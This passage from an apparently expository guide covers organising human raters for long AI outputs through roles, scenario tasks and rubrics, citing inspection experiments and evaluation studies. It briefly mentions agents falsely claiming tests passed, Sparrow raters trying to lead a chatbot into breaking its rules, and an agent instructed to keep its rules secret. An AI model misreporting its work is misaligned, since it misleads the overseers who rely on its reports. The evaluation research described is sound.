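| Defect in nobody's role, all three at 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 49% |

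If a specialist has a 0.7 probability of finding a defect, each colleague needs a probability of about 0.15 of finding it too for the team to match a team of generalists. Below that, the generalists find more. Even at 0.2, specializing gains only three percentage points, although the specialist is nearly twice as good as a generalist. The gain would be much larger if raters kept noticing defects outside their role, so the instructions should tell them to log every defect they see, whatever their role.

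It is uncertain whether raters assigned to look for one kind of problem still notice others. Basili and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers given a procedure for one class of defects found more defects of that class and no fewer of the others. Regnell and colleagues summarise a later experiment with 30 students in which readers did not find more defects in the target class.

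The formula also assumes that one rater's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether another rater found it. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that this assumption is too optimistic when people use the same method, unless every defect is equally hard to find. If one generalist misses a defect, it is probably hard to find, and the next generalist will probably miss it too.

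In their model, a method's probability of missing a defect varies from one defect to another. The chance that two separate uses of the method both miss a randomly chosen defect is the square of the average miss probability plus the variance of the miss probabilities. This chance is therefore higher when some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard, and each of our generalists has a 0.7 probability of finding each easy one and a 0.1 probability of finding each hard one. The average is still 0.4, but together the three now find 97% of the easy defects and 27% of the hard ones, or 62% overall instead of 78%.

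When two people use different methods, the covariance between their miss probabilities replaces the variance. It is negative if the defects that are hard for one person tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then finds more defects than independence would predict. Roles are meant to produce this effect. Suppose the three roles in our example have equal shares of the defects, and each specialist has a 70% chance of finding a defect in their own role and a 20% chance elsewhere. Each specialist then finds only 37% of all defects. By the formula, three readers with a uniform 37% chance would together find 75%, but the three specialists find 81%.

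The NASA experiment gives some idea of how large this effect is. If we put the individual results for the general documents into the formula, teams reading as usual would be expected to find 57% of the errors, and teams with roles 69%. They found 48% and 62%. Both fell short, as we'd expect if some errors were hard for everyone, but the teams with roles fell short by slightly less. Most of their advantage came from each person finding more errors, and only a little from different people finding different ones.

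The Lund results also cast doubt on the example, which puts a specialist at 0.7 and colleagues at 0.1 or 0.2. A difference that large would probably have shown up even with five readers per role. Giving someone a role description may not make them much of a specialist. The difference between a tax lawyer and a layperson reading a tax memo could be far larger, but none of these experiments measured a difference like that.

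### Three roles for a research report

A city's transport department might ask a model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones and receive a 9,000-word report. An organiser could assign raters to three roles.

| Role | Who could fill it | What they try to produce | A defect they might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source checker | A careful reader with access to the cited documents | A list of claims matched to sources | The report describes a trial of 12 buses as a trial of 120 |
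| Domain expert | An engineer who has worked with electric buses | Their own estimate of the main result | The estimated range ignores winter weather |
| Person who must act on it | The manager of the bus fleet | A draft purchasing plan | The report gives the price of the buses but not of the chargers |

These roles depend on both expertise and standpoint. The source checker needs patience more than knowledge of buses, although some sources will be too technical for a layperson. Someone pretending to be a domain expert can't replace one. The last role should go to the actual fleet manager if possible, or to someone who has done a similar job, because the most useful complaints come from people who try to take the next step and get stuck.

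All three should receive the whole report, for the reason shown in the Osaka experiment, but each can read some parts faster than others. The source checker can move quickly through a section without factual claims, and the fleet manager can skim a technical appendix. At NASA's rate of two hours for a report of this length, three readings take six hours, compared with 7.5 hours for one person at Gilb's pace. Opening the sources and drafting the plan will take additional time.

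Basili and colleagues suggest choosing roles according to the defects common in a given kind of document. If a model's reports tend to leave out practical details, the organiser could have two people read as the fleet manager and drop a different role. A pilot on ten or twenty reports would help the organiser choose. If the domain expert and the source checker keep handing in almost the same list, one of them could take a different role.

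For a legal memo, the roles could be a citation checker, a lawyer who practises in the relevant jurisdiction, and the client. For a code change reviewed by a code analyst and a tester, Laitenberger and colleagues suggest adding a maintainer if defects still get through, since the maintainer will have to modify the code later. For an agent trace, one reader could compare the agent's statements with the results its tools returned, and another could be someone who would have to fix the agent's mistakes.

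### Ways in which roles fail

Some defects fall outside every rater's role. For example, the bus report might assume a battery life of eight years in the cost section and twelve in the emissions section. Both figures have a source, the engineer finds both plausible, and the fleet manager only needs one of them. In the example above, the team has a 49% chance of catching such a defect, against 78% for three generalists. Specialists who catch a defect with probability 0.7 inside their role and 0.2 outside it have a small advantage over generalists, but it disappears if more than about one defect in 13 falls outside all the roles. A quick extra reading of the whole report for inconsistencies is therefore even more useful when the other readers have roles.

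Giving raters a role they lack the skills for is a more serious problem. Telling a rater to read "as a battery engineer" doesn't teach them anything about batteries, and a team of such specialists finds only 62% in the example. In the NASA experiment, years of experience in a role had little to do with how many errors people found, but all the participants were professional software developers, and a designer knows roughly what a tester does. The result doesn't mean that a layperson can stand in for an engineer. If near-experts defer to a model's judgment more often than deep experts, people with no relevant knowledge may well do so even more.

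Experienced people can ignore the role they are given. One NASA developer admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." In an experiment with 66 students that Regnell and colleagues summarise, roles helped readers with little or moderate experience but gave no significant benefit to the most experienced. At Bosch, the researchers collected the descriptions and test cases that people had written and confirmed that everyone had followed their role. An organiser of ratings can check the source list or the purchasing plan in the same way. But it makes little sense to insist on the prescribed method if an expert's own method works better.

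Finally, roles make it hard to measure agreement between raters. With one person in each role, no two raters make the same judgment. Comparing the defects that different roles find doesn't help, because roles are supposed to produce different findings and a low overlap could mean that they are working. Roles also complicate any estimate of missed defects that relies on the overlap between raters.

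Martynov and colleagues avoided this problem by having at least two people from the assigned panels score each criterion, which at least doubles the work. A cheaper solution is to put a second person in every role for one report in five. This raises the cost of rating by 20% and lets the organiser compare one source checker with another and one engineer with another.

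## Giving each rater a task to carry out on the text

A rater can accept a role and open every page of a report but still only skim it. In the experiments on perspective-based reading, each role came with written work, which may explain much of the benefit. A scenario assigns such work with or without a role, and someone else can check what the rater produces.

### Questions that are too easy to answer

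A rater can answer yes in good faith to a typical checklist question such as "Are the figures correct?" after only glancing at a table, and nobody can distinguish that answer from one given by a rater who added up every column. The instruction "Recompute the total in each table and record it" targets the same defect but requires the rater to produce a number. If the rows add up to 412 but the report and the rater both give 421, the organiser can see that something went wrong.

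Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, worked on this problem while reviewing designs for the flight software of a US Navy aircraft. They wanted reviewers to confirm that the stated assumptions about a module were enough to build each of its functions. A reviewer could say yes without reading anything, so Parnas and Weiss instead asked, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" The designers then read the answers and could ask reviewers to defend them.

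*Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) turns several conventional review questions into tasks. For example, "Is the performance of each program adequately specified?" becomes an instruction to write down each program's maximum execution time. Clements adds that reviewers often find it easier to give designers the answer the designers want. Raters of AI outputs don't face a designer, but those who earn a flat fee per item also have a reason to say yes, because it lets them finish sooner.

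Parnas and Weiss report that their method found many more errors than a conventional review would, but they give no counts. Later experiments tested scenarios, each aimed at one class of defect, such as inconsistent data types. Regnell and colleagues summarise five of these experiments. At the University of Maryland, readers with scenarios found significantly more defects than readers with a checklist or no method. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and got the same result. Experiments in Bari and Linköping found no significant advantage for scenarios over a checklist, and one at Strathclyde found an advantage on only one of two documents.

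A meta-analysis described by Regnell and colleagues gives two possible reasons why two of the experiments succeeded. Their participants knew the notation better, and they lived in the United States, where more cars had cruise control, the subject of one of the documents. Neither explanation can be tested with the data. If familiarity does matter, a scenario will help raters who already understand the material more than it helps those who don't.

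### What a scenario should contain

A usable scenario has five parts. The examples in the table come from a check of the cost section in the report on electric buses.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Defect type | Totals that don't follow from their inputs |
| Passage | Every table in the cost section |
| Action | Recompute each total from the rows |
| Evidence to record | The inputs, their units and the new total |
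| Stopping rule | After the last table, or after ten minutes on any one table |

The organiser should name the passages so that raters don't choose them by intuition. The stopping rule matters most when a search fails. Without one, a rater might give up on a missing source after a minute or search for an hour, and would log "not found" either way.

Raters should record their evidence separately from their verdict. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) sets out a protocol that does this for labelling a customer-service agent's actions in a trace. Annotators record each action, the step where it begins and the surrounding events that support the label, and they may abstain. Li and colleagues tested the protocol on two separate runs of a language model, with no human annotators. The two sets of labels overlapped by 0.982, where 1 is identical, but the overlap fell to 0.798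 when the supporting events also had to match. Two people who both mark a claim "unsupported" may likewise have looked at different evidence. Li and colleagues stress that even the higher figure doesn't show that the labels were right.

More detailed instructions aren't necessarily better. Regnell and colleagues describe an experiment in Trondheim with 48 participants, some of whom received extra guidance on how to apply perspective-based reading. Those who received the guidance took longer, reported fewer suspected defects, and had no higher a detection rate. Five or six short steps are probably enough.

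### Three scenarios for long outputs

The scenarios below are untested drafts, and an organiser should adjust the time limits after a pilot. A rater who traces citations to their sources could receive these instructions:

1. Look for claims that the cited source doesn't support. Check every citation attached to a number, a legal rule or a recommendation.
2. Before opening the source, write down what it would have to say for the claim to be true.
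3. Open the source itself, even if the report quotes from it, and find the relevant passage.
4. Copy the passage and its page number next to the claim. Compare the figures, the dates, the people or things studied, and qualifications such as "up to".
5. Record "supported", "partly supported", "contradicted", "not found" or "could not open".
6. After ten minutes on one citation, write down where you looked and move on. Stop when every citation in step 1 has a verdict.

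The second step makes it harder to accept a passage just because it is about the right subject. At six minutes each, 30 such citations take three hours, which is longer than reading the whole report at NASA's maximum rate for requirements.

Redoing a calculation is usually quicker:

1. Look for results that don't follow from their inputs. Check every total, percentage and growth rate in the summary, and the tables behind them.
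2. For each input, write down the value, the unit and where it comes from.
3. Calculate the result yourself without looking at the report's answer.
4. Record both results. Log a defect if they differ by more than rounding, or if you can't establish the unit or origin of an input.
5. If the report doesn't give enough data to repeat a calculation, record what is missing and move on. Stop after the last result in step 1.

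One of the failed agent runs collected in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why writing down units matters. A group of agents had to plan a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for $1,200. One agent found a room at $317 a night and recorded $317 as the price of both nights. With flights at $596, the plan seemed to cost $913 before food and local transport, and a rater who only added the numbers again would have confirmed that total. The correct figure is $1,230, which is already over budget. Another agent later fixed an unrelated $100 error in the same budget but didn't correct the room price. The original search result didn't state the unit, so a rater would also have needed the task's pricing rules.

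A scenario for agent traces needs a careful definition. Developers may want to know the first step that made failure unavoidable, but in the Fort Lauderdale run the wrong price entered the record at step 73, and the agents could have corrected it at any time before they delivered the plan at step 220. Read literally, failure became unavoidable only near the end, which is little help to someone trying to fix the system. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that nobody repaired. Other collections of failed runs use different definitions, and one of them marks the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign separately. The version below follows Zhang and colleagues, including their rules for awkward cases:

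1. Look for the earliest unrepaired error that made the run fail. Begin with the task, the final result and the reason for the failure.
2. Work backwards from the final result and list each step that passed the error on, until you reach the step that introduced it.
3. Ignore errors that an agent later corrected. If an agent faithfully carried out a faulty instruction, choose the instruction. If it departed from a sound instruction, choose the departure. Don't choose a later check that merely missed the error.
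4. Record the step number, the role responsible, a quotation from the step and a sentence linking it to the failure. Add a second candidate if you have one.
5. Stop when you have read the steps that supplied the chosen step with its information and found no earlier source of the error. After 40 minutes, record your best candidate and mark it as uncertain, or abstain.

### Similar tasks in AI rating

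DeepMind gave raters something close to a scenario when it trained Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each rater saw one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The trained chatbot broke the rule in 8% of these conversations.

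The task specifies a defect type and an action, with a transcript as evidence. But Sparrow's raters helped to create the text they judged, whereas a rater can't steer a finished legal memo towards a mistake. Each rule makes sense without the others, which is useful for long outputs because a rater can work on one rule at a time. Glaese and colleagues say their rules are not comprehensive, and their raters sometimes disagreed about whether the chatbot had broken one.

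For factual answers, Sparrow's raters also saw the search result the chatbot had used, so they didn't have to do their own research. This is a quick way to trace citations, but an excerpt can leave out the sentence that contradicts it, so raters in the scenario above go to the full source.

A year later, raters in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) marked errors in answers to factual questions, with the relevant source passages beside them. They used three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; wrong or unverifiable facts; and missing information. For missing information, they also marked the source sentences that contained it. They then rewrote the answer to correct every error they had marked. The rewriting effectively makes this a scenario, because a rater can't correct a fact without working out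 what it should be.

The work took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. But the reference answers averaged only about 65 words. If the time grew in proportion to length, a 9,000-word report would take nearly 14 hours.

Raters agreed more on each error category than on which answer was better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the categories' more concrete definitions. Raters rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. An organiser who compares raters' marks should therefore do so sentence by sentence.

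Later work has extended this to longer answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave four annotators pairs of answers based on news articles, reviews, encyclopedia entries and research papers. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better answer. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a simple choice. Most of the time seems to go into reading and deciding, so an organiser who already collects pairwise comparisons can get the reasons too for about 9% more annotator time.

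The annotators' highlights are less exact than an inspector's log. They average about 80 words each, so an editor would still have to find the fault within a paragraph. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on exact passages. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that they never asked annotators to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked didn't necessarily disagree with a colleague who marked it. For the same reason, the extra 36 seconds covers only writing down what a rater happened to notice. A scenario that makes the rater check every citation will add far more time.

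### How far raters agree on a long agent trace

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps each, in software repair, travel planning and other areas. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science identified the role responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error began, and explained their choices. They typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run.

For 294 of the runs, at least two students had worked independently, which gave 310 pairs of judgments to compare.

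| Comparison | Share of the 310 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same role | 66.1% |
| Exactly the same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

Agreement on the exact step is far above chance. The median run had 145 steps, and two random guesses in a run of that length would match less than 1% of the time. Agreement on the role is less impressive than it looks because some of the systems had only two roles, which makes chance matches more likely.

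Unclear boundaries between steps cause some of the disagreement. In the Fort Lauderdale run, the agent recorded five room prices in one go, as steps 73 to 77, and misread all of them. The official answer is step 73, but the room the agents eventually booked appears in step 74, so a careful rater could defend either. But of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other, and 101 also blamed different roles. In most of these cases, the two students probably had different explanations of why the run failed.

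Better instructions can only partly solve this. A scenario can define a decisive error and specify who is to blame for a faulty instruction, but when a run contains several errors, someone still has to judge which one made it fail. Two people who recompute the same total, by contrast, should get the same number. Organisers should therefore place less trust in one person's answer the more a task depends on tracing cause and effect across a long record.

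Limited time may be another reason the students disagreed. The runs average about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take about two hours to read at an ordinary pace, so the students can't have read everything in 40 minutes. They had factual summaries written by a language model to help them navigate, and presumably jumped to the parts that looked relevant. Two people who jump to different parts can easily choose different errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether more time would have helped or report whether people agreed less on longer runs.

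Practice might help too. In a trial round on 100 other runs, students agreed on the exact step in only 24.7% of pairs and on the role in 53.7%. The team then kept the same definition of the decisive error but improved how students searched the record and wrote down evidence. But the later runs may have been easier.

The models tested can't take over this job. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of six automated methods found the official step in 30% of a 200-run sample. Stronger models have since appeared.

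For important failures, two people should search separately and a third should settle disagreements by reading their reasons. In LongRCA Bench, two experts searched separately, and a final check removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. For routine failures, one rater's answer is still a useful lead, as long as a developer reads the evidence before changing anything.

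### What a targeted reader overlooks

The main objection to scenarios is that people miss what they aren't looking for. A rater who spends two hours recomputing totals may not notice that the bus report never mentions drivers' training. The software experiments on narrow tasks had conflicting results, so they offer little reassurance about a 30-page report on an unfamiliar subject.

Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people for overall reviews, in case the questionnaires had left something out. An organiser of ratings can likewise ask one person to read the text without a set task. That person should not have carried out any of the scenarios, so that they don't start with a list of problems to look for. The extra reader who looks for inconsistencies could do both jobs in one reading, though that reading would be slightly less open-ended.

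The free reading also shows which scenarios to write. CH-Wang and colleagues began with a pilot in which three people marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers then grouped these comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. An organiser could do the same with the first 20 reports, write scenarios for the most serious recurring faults, and add another whenever the free reader keeps finding a fault the scenarios miss. The method depends on a good free reader, because a type of fault that nobody notices will never get a scenario.

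None of the AI projects above compared a scenario with free reading of the same outputs. Glaese and colleagues had their raters attack a chatbot, and CH-Wang and colleagues compared how long two procedures took but did not count missed errors. A proper test would use long model outputs with seeded errors and randomly assign raters to read freely, answer a checklist or follow a scenario. All raters would have the same amount of time and no roles. The test would count false alarms, and it would count errors within the scenario's target separately from those outside it. If raters with a scenario found more of the targeted errors and about as many of the others, the objection would be much weaker. If they found fewer of the others, the difference would show how many missed errors the untargeted reading has to catch.

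## Writing a short rubric and checking its scores

Reviewers can find what is wrong with one report by recomputing its totals and tracing its citations. An organiser who also has to decide which reports are good enough, or whether a new model writes better ones than the old, needs scores that are comparable across outputs, which a rubric can give. Its criteria resemble the questions on an inspector's checklist, but they also determine a score, so a pointless criterion changes the result as well as wasting the reader's time.

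### Where criteria come from

According to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, an inspection checklist directs reviewers to areas that have caused problems before. NASA lets moderators take checklist items from approved checklists, records of earlier quality problems or expert judgment, and tells them to fit each list to the reader's perspective.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, did something similar for AI agents. They set aside 20,000 recorded sessions from two agent programs, one for coding and one for everyday work such as scheduling. One language model listed apparent misbehaviour in the sessions and another grouped the duplicates. The researchers then selected the 28 recurring kinds that leave a visible sign in the record. These include claiming that tests passed without running any and repeating a failed action unchanged.

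The researchers also let nine leading models take over at points where an earlier agent had gone wrong. On average, the models responded acceptably only 26.7% of the time, so old failures seem to predict new ones well, even in different models. But a list made this way will never include faults that leave no visible sign, such as a poor choice of strategy.

Past faults also can't cover the particular needs of a new request. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote criteria from the request alone. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest stops and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. Because the experts saw no responses, they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. An organiser can use both methods by collecting faults from earlier reports and finishing the rubric before anyone reads the reports it will score.

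### One checkable statement per criterion

A criterion should make a single claim that a rater can verify from the available material. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, first examined 300 criteria written by people, then removed about 6% of their whole collection as ambiguous or unverifiable. They rejected criteria that depended on personal preference, relied on missing information or combined several independent conditions. One required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date, so two careful raters could disagree and both be right. A rater could check "The report uses electricity prices from 2026 or later."

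Peng and colleagues scored every criterion as yes or no. They thought a graded scale requires more design work and leaves more to subjective calibration. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested both kinds of criteria in *Autorubric*, a software framework for scoring with rubrics. A Gemini model judged 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known correct labels. It gave the correct label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, such as helpfulness, it chose the correct level only 38 to 58% of the time, but it was within one level 85 to 93% of the time.

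This comparison is unfair to graded scales because a judge with two options will be right more often by luck, and the test had only one yes-or-no criterion. It also says little about human raters. Still, most of the errors were between neighbouring levels, so these are the boundaries that most need a definition. For the report on electric buses, a criterion on whether the recommendation follows from the results could have three levels:

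- 0: The results contradict the recommendation.
- 1: The results support the recommendation, but the report leaves out a condition, such as that it holds only for short routes.
- 2: The results support the recommendation, and the report states the conditions.

A rater who hesitates between 1 and 2 only has to check whether a condition is missing. Labels such as "fair" and "good" would leave the rater guessing what the organiser meant. If the organiser can't write down the difference between two levels, it is better to merge them.

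Min and colleagues had three judge models score each response from 0 to 5, and passed the response if its average score was at least 4. This method gives a pass-or-fail decision while keeping some detail for later analysis.

Raters also need an option for criteria they can't judge, for instance because the source is behind a paywall. Rao and Callison-Burch include one and let the organiser skip the criterion, give it zero or award part of the points. Skipping it is fair if the rater lacked access, but not if the report gave a reference that nobody can find.

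### Merging criteria and setting weights

If a rubric contains both "All figures are correct" and "The cost table adds up", one wrong total in that table fails both criteria and deducts twice as many points as the organiser intended. For RubricBench, two experts drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts, keeping only the criteria both experts agreed on. A further check removed overlaps and contradictions. A smaller team can check for overlap by scoring ten reports and looking for pairs of criteria that nearly always fail together.

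The rubric below is a draft for the bus report. Most of its criteria come from the faults in earlier examples.

| Criterion | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure in the summary matches the body of the report | Yes or no | 3 |
| The cost comparison includes chargers | Yes or no | 3 |
| The recommendation follows from the results | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 |
| The range estimate allows for winter weather | Yes or no | 2 |
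| All sections assume the same battery life | Yes or no | 2 |
| The report says which routes electric buses could serve | Yes or no | 1 |
| The report says what evidence would change its recommendation | Yes or no | 1 |
| Every source cited for the recommendation supports it | Yes or no | Must pass |

Rao and Callison-Burch calculate the score as a weighted average. Each criterion earns between 0 and 1, so the middle level of a three-level scale counts as 0.5:

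Score = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Criteria with negative weights subtract a penalty, and the software keeps the final score between 0 and 1. The seven weights in the table add up to 15. A report that leaves out the chargers loses 3 points. If its recommendation also reaches only the middle level, it loses another 1.5 and scores 10.5 ÷ 15, or 70%.

A fleet manager who follows the report will run out of money, even though its score of 70% sounds acceptable. A weighted average lets strengths make up for unrelated weaknesses, so the last criterion has no weight and a report that fails it is rejected whatever its score. Arguably, a report that fails on the chargers should be rejected too. An organiser should keep such conditions to the few faults that make a report unusable, since otherwise almost every report will fail.

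Organisers can also work out weights from people's choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) compiled 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need an explanation. They used software and language models to score a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities, then calculated which qualities best predicted the preferred answer. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, while factuality had only a moderate one.

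These weights describe what readers like, and much of the data comes from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Readers can't mark an answer down for a false claim they don't notice, so for a rubric meant to find faults that readers miss, it is better to base the weights on how much harm each fault would do.

### How long a rubric should be

Most advice on checklist length comes from experience. A CM Crossroads columnist complains in *checklists* that nobody has the patience to apply 30 items to every file in a 500-line code change. NASA's rules for inspectors' checklists set no maximum length. RubricBench required experts to write between two and ten criteria for each request, but this was a project rule, not a test result.

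None of these sources cites an experiment to support a limit. The software experiments described earlier compared checklists to roles and scenarios, but did not test short checklists against long ones. The 27 questions used at Bosch may have been too many or too few.

In the nearest thing to a test of rubric length, Zhang and colleagues gave a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, some or all of the human-written criteria for each pair of responses and asked it to pick the better one. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. Most of the rubrics had only four to six criteria, so "eight" usually meant the whole rubric. The result is therefore a reason to keep the criteria that experts consider essential, but it doesn't show that longer rubrics are better. People also get tired, unlike a model, so the best number of criteria for them could be lower.

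Experts often write more than eight criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes rubrics for 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing questions for a client, and 21 of the 30 have more than eight criteria. The table compares several collections of rubrics, using the average time per criterion from POLLUX, the Russian writing test, where raters also had to justify each score.

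| Rubrics | Criteria per output | Time at 3.1 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| General requests in RubricBench | Usually 4 to 6 | 12 to 19 minutes |
| University chemistry answers | 6 to 8 | 19 to 25 minutes |
| Legal tasks | 13 on average, from 2 to 26 | 41 minutes |
| AI research questions | 14 on average | 44 minutes |
| POLLUX | 16 on average | 50 minutes |

The chemistry and research figures come from Rao and Callison-Burch, who used both collections to test their software.

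Cutting a rubric from 16 criteria to eight reduces the rating time from 50 minutes to 25, which leaves time for a second rater. Whether this finds more faults depends on which criteria remain. If a rater who checks a criterion has a 70% chance of noticing the fault it names, one rater with all 16 criteria finds 70% of the faults they cover. Two independent raters with the same eight criteria find 91% of the faults those eight cover. The two raters therefore find at least as many faults if the eight criteria cover at least 77% of the faults covered by all 16. The true threshold is somewhat higher because two raters tend to miss the same difficult faults. If a few kinds of fault are much more common than the rest, eight well-chosen criteria could easily meet it.

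The calculation looks worse for long reports because a second rater also has to read the text. If scoring time is added to the two hours needed to read a 9,000-word report, one rater with 16 criteria needs about 2 hours 50 minutes. Two raters with eight criteria each need a combined 4 hours 50 minutes. Halving the rubric saves only 15% of the first rater's time, so with long outputs the best reason for a short rubric is that raters can keep all of it in mind while they read.

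### Checking one criterion at a time

RuVerBench, built by Peng and colleagues, shows how well people can judge whether a long output meets a single criterion. About two thirds of its 2,458 judgments concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens.

Some of the criteria are easy to misjudge. In one example, an agent had a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords or mention this rule to the user. When the user asked for a secret key, the agent refused and explained that a rule prohibited sharing it. A judge model approved, apparently because the agent had protected the key. But the criterion was whether the agent had kept its instructions to itself, and the agent had revealed the rule.

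Peng and colleagues tested several professional annotation teams, chose the most accurate one for each type of output and trained it further. A separate group of their own then judged every case independently. The two groups gave the same answer 90.4% of the time, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.81. This agreement is very high for ratings of long text, although the researchers had first removed the most ambiguous criteria.

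The work took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per criterion. Those 12 minutes cover both judgments and resolving any disagreement, so each judgment took about six minutes at most. At this pace, one rater would need almost an hour and a half to apply 14 criteria to an output. Scoring them all together should be quicker, since the rater has to get to know the text only once.

The best models judged whether criteria were met about as well as people did. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of met and unmet criteria that a judge identifies correctly. The human groups averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding records. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records. Stronger models have appeared since. Organisers could let a model make a first pass over simple criteria such as formatting, where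 models were most reliable, if they check a sample of its scores on their own kind of output.

### When a model writes the rubric

RuVerBench started with criteria that people had already written. Writing criteria is harder for a model than applying them. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of responses that Zhang and colleagues selected because judges easily get them wrong. In many pairs, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. For 100 of the pairs, two people judged which response was better, once with a rubric by experts and once with one by a Gemini model.

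| Who judged | Expert-written rubric | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people with the model's rubric did only slightly better than chance. The study was small, with two judges and 100 pairs, but a 31-point difference is too large to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear how much either rubric helped or harmed. People might have scored above 61% without one, in which case the model's rubric made them less accurate.

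The model-written rubrics failed mostly because they had the wrong criteria. One user wanted to know the savings on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The experts wanted the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so it passed a response that assumed a 3% rate and failed one that asked for the rate. Another user requested a program that would translate every database query from one language to another. The experts wanted the response to acknowledge that this was unrealistic, but the model's rubric required it to use a particular software library that the user had never mentioned.

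Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics written by five automatic methods with the experts' rubrics. The methods reproduced between 26 and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54 and 76% of the methods' own criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't help much. Newer models may do better, but an organiser who lets a model draft a rubric should still have an expert look for missing requirements. The expert can ask what a competent professional would refuse to do, or would ask about before starting.

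### How lawyers scored and compared legal work

JudgmentBench tests whether raters should use a rubric. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. The 30 tasks and their rubrics came from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for law firms. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

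The researchers constructed the quality levels themselves, so they had a known order against which to test both methods. If they had asked other lawyers which output was best, the answer would have depended on the method those lawyers used. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience confirmed that the differences between levels resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The team deliberately kept the differences subtle, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons.

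Each lawyer alternated between methods from task to task, either scoring all three outputs with the rubric or comparing them in the three possible pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

| Result | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, lawyers combined | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the better output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
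| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking matches the intended order, and 0 means it is unrelated to that order. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is large, but it comes from combining about 17 lawyers' judgments per task for each method. If each lawyer is right slightly more often than not, a large group will usually get the order right. Most organisers have two or three raters, so the second row is more relevant to them. A single comparison was right about two thirds of the time. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 74% of the time if their judgments were independent.

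Averaging more rubric scores helps less when the rubric is flawed. The average becomes more stable, but the ranking still depends on the same criteria. A higher-quality output and a lower-quality one received the same score on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. Excellent outputs scored higher than intermediate ones on 14.1% of criteria and lower on 10.5%. The criteria mostly tested whether an output covered certain points, and outputs at all three quality levels often did.

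A tie can still help to find faults. If two memos overlook a deadline, they tie at zero on that criterion, and the organiser learns that neither is safe to send. But a criterion that nearly every output passes can't help to rank them. An organiser who needs a ranking could replace that criterion with a more demanding one, though they should keep it if it guards against a rare but disastrous fault.

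Penalties can also distort a score. GPT-5.4, which scored the same outputs with the same rubrics, gave higher-quality outputs more points but also deducted more from them, possibly because they were usually longer and had more room for mistakes. Without the deductions, its average score was higher for excellent outputs than for intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them. Removing penalties made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

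### Why the result may not carry over

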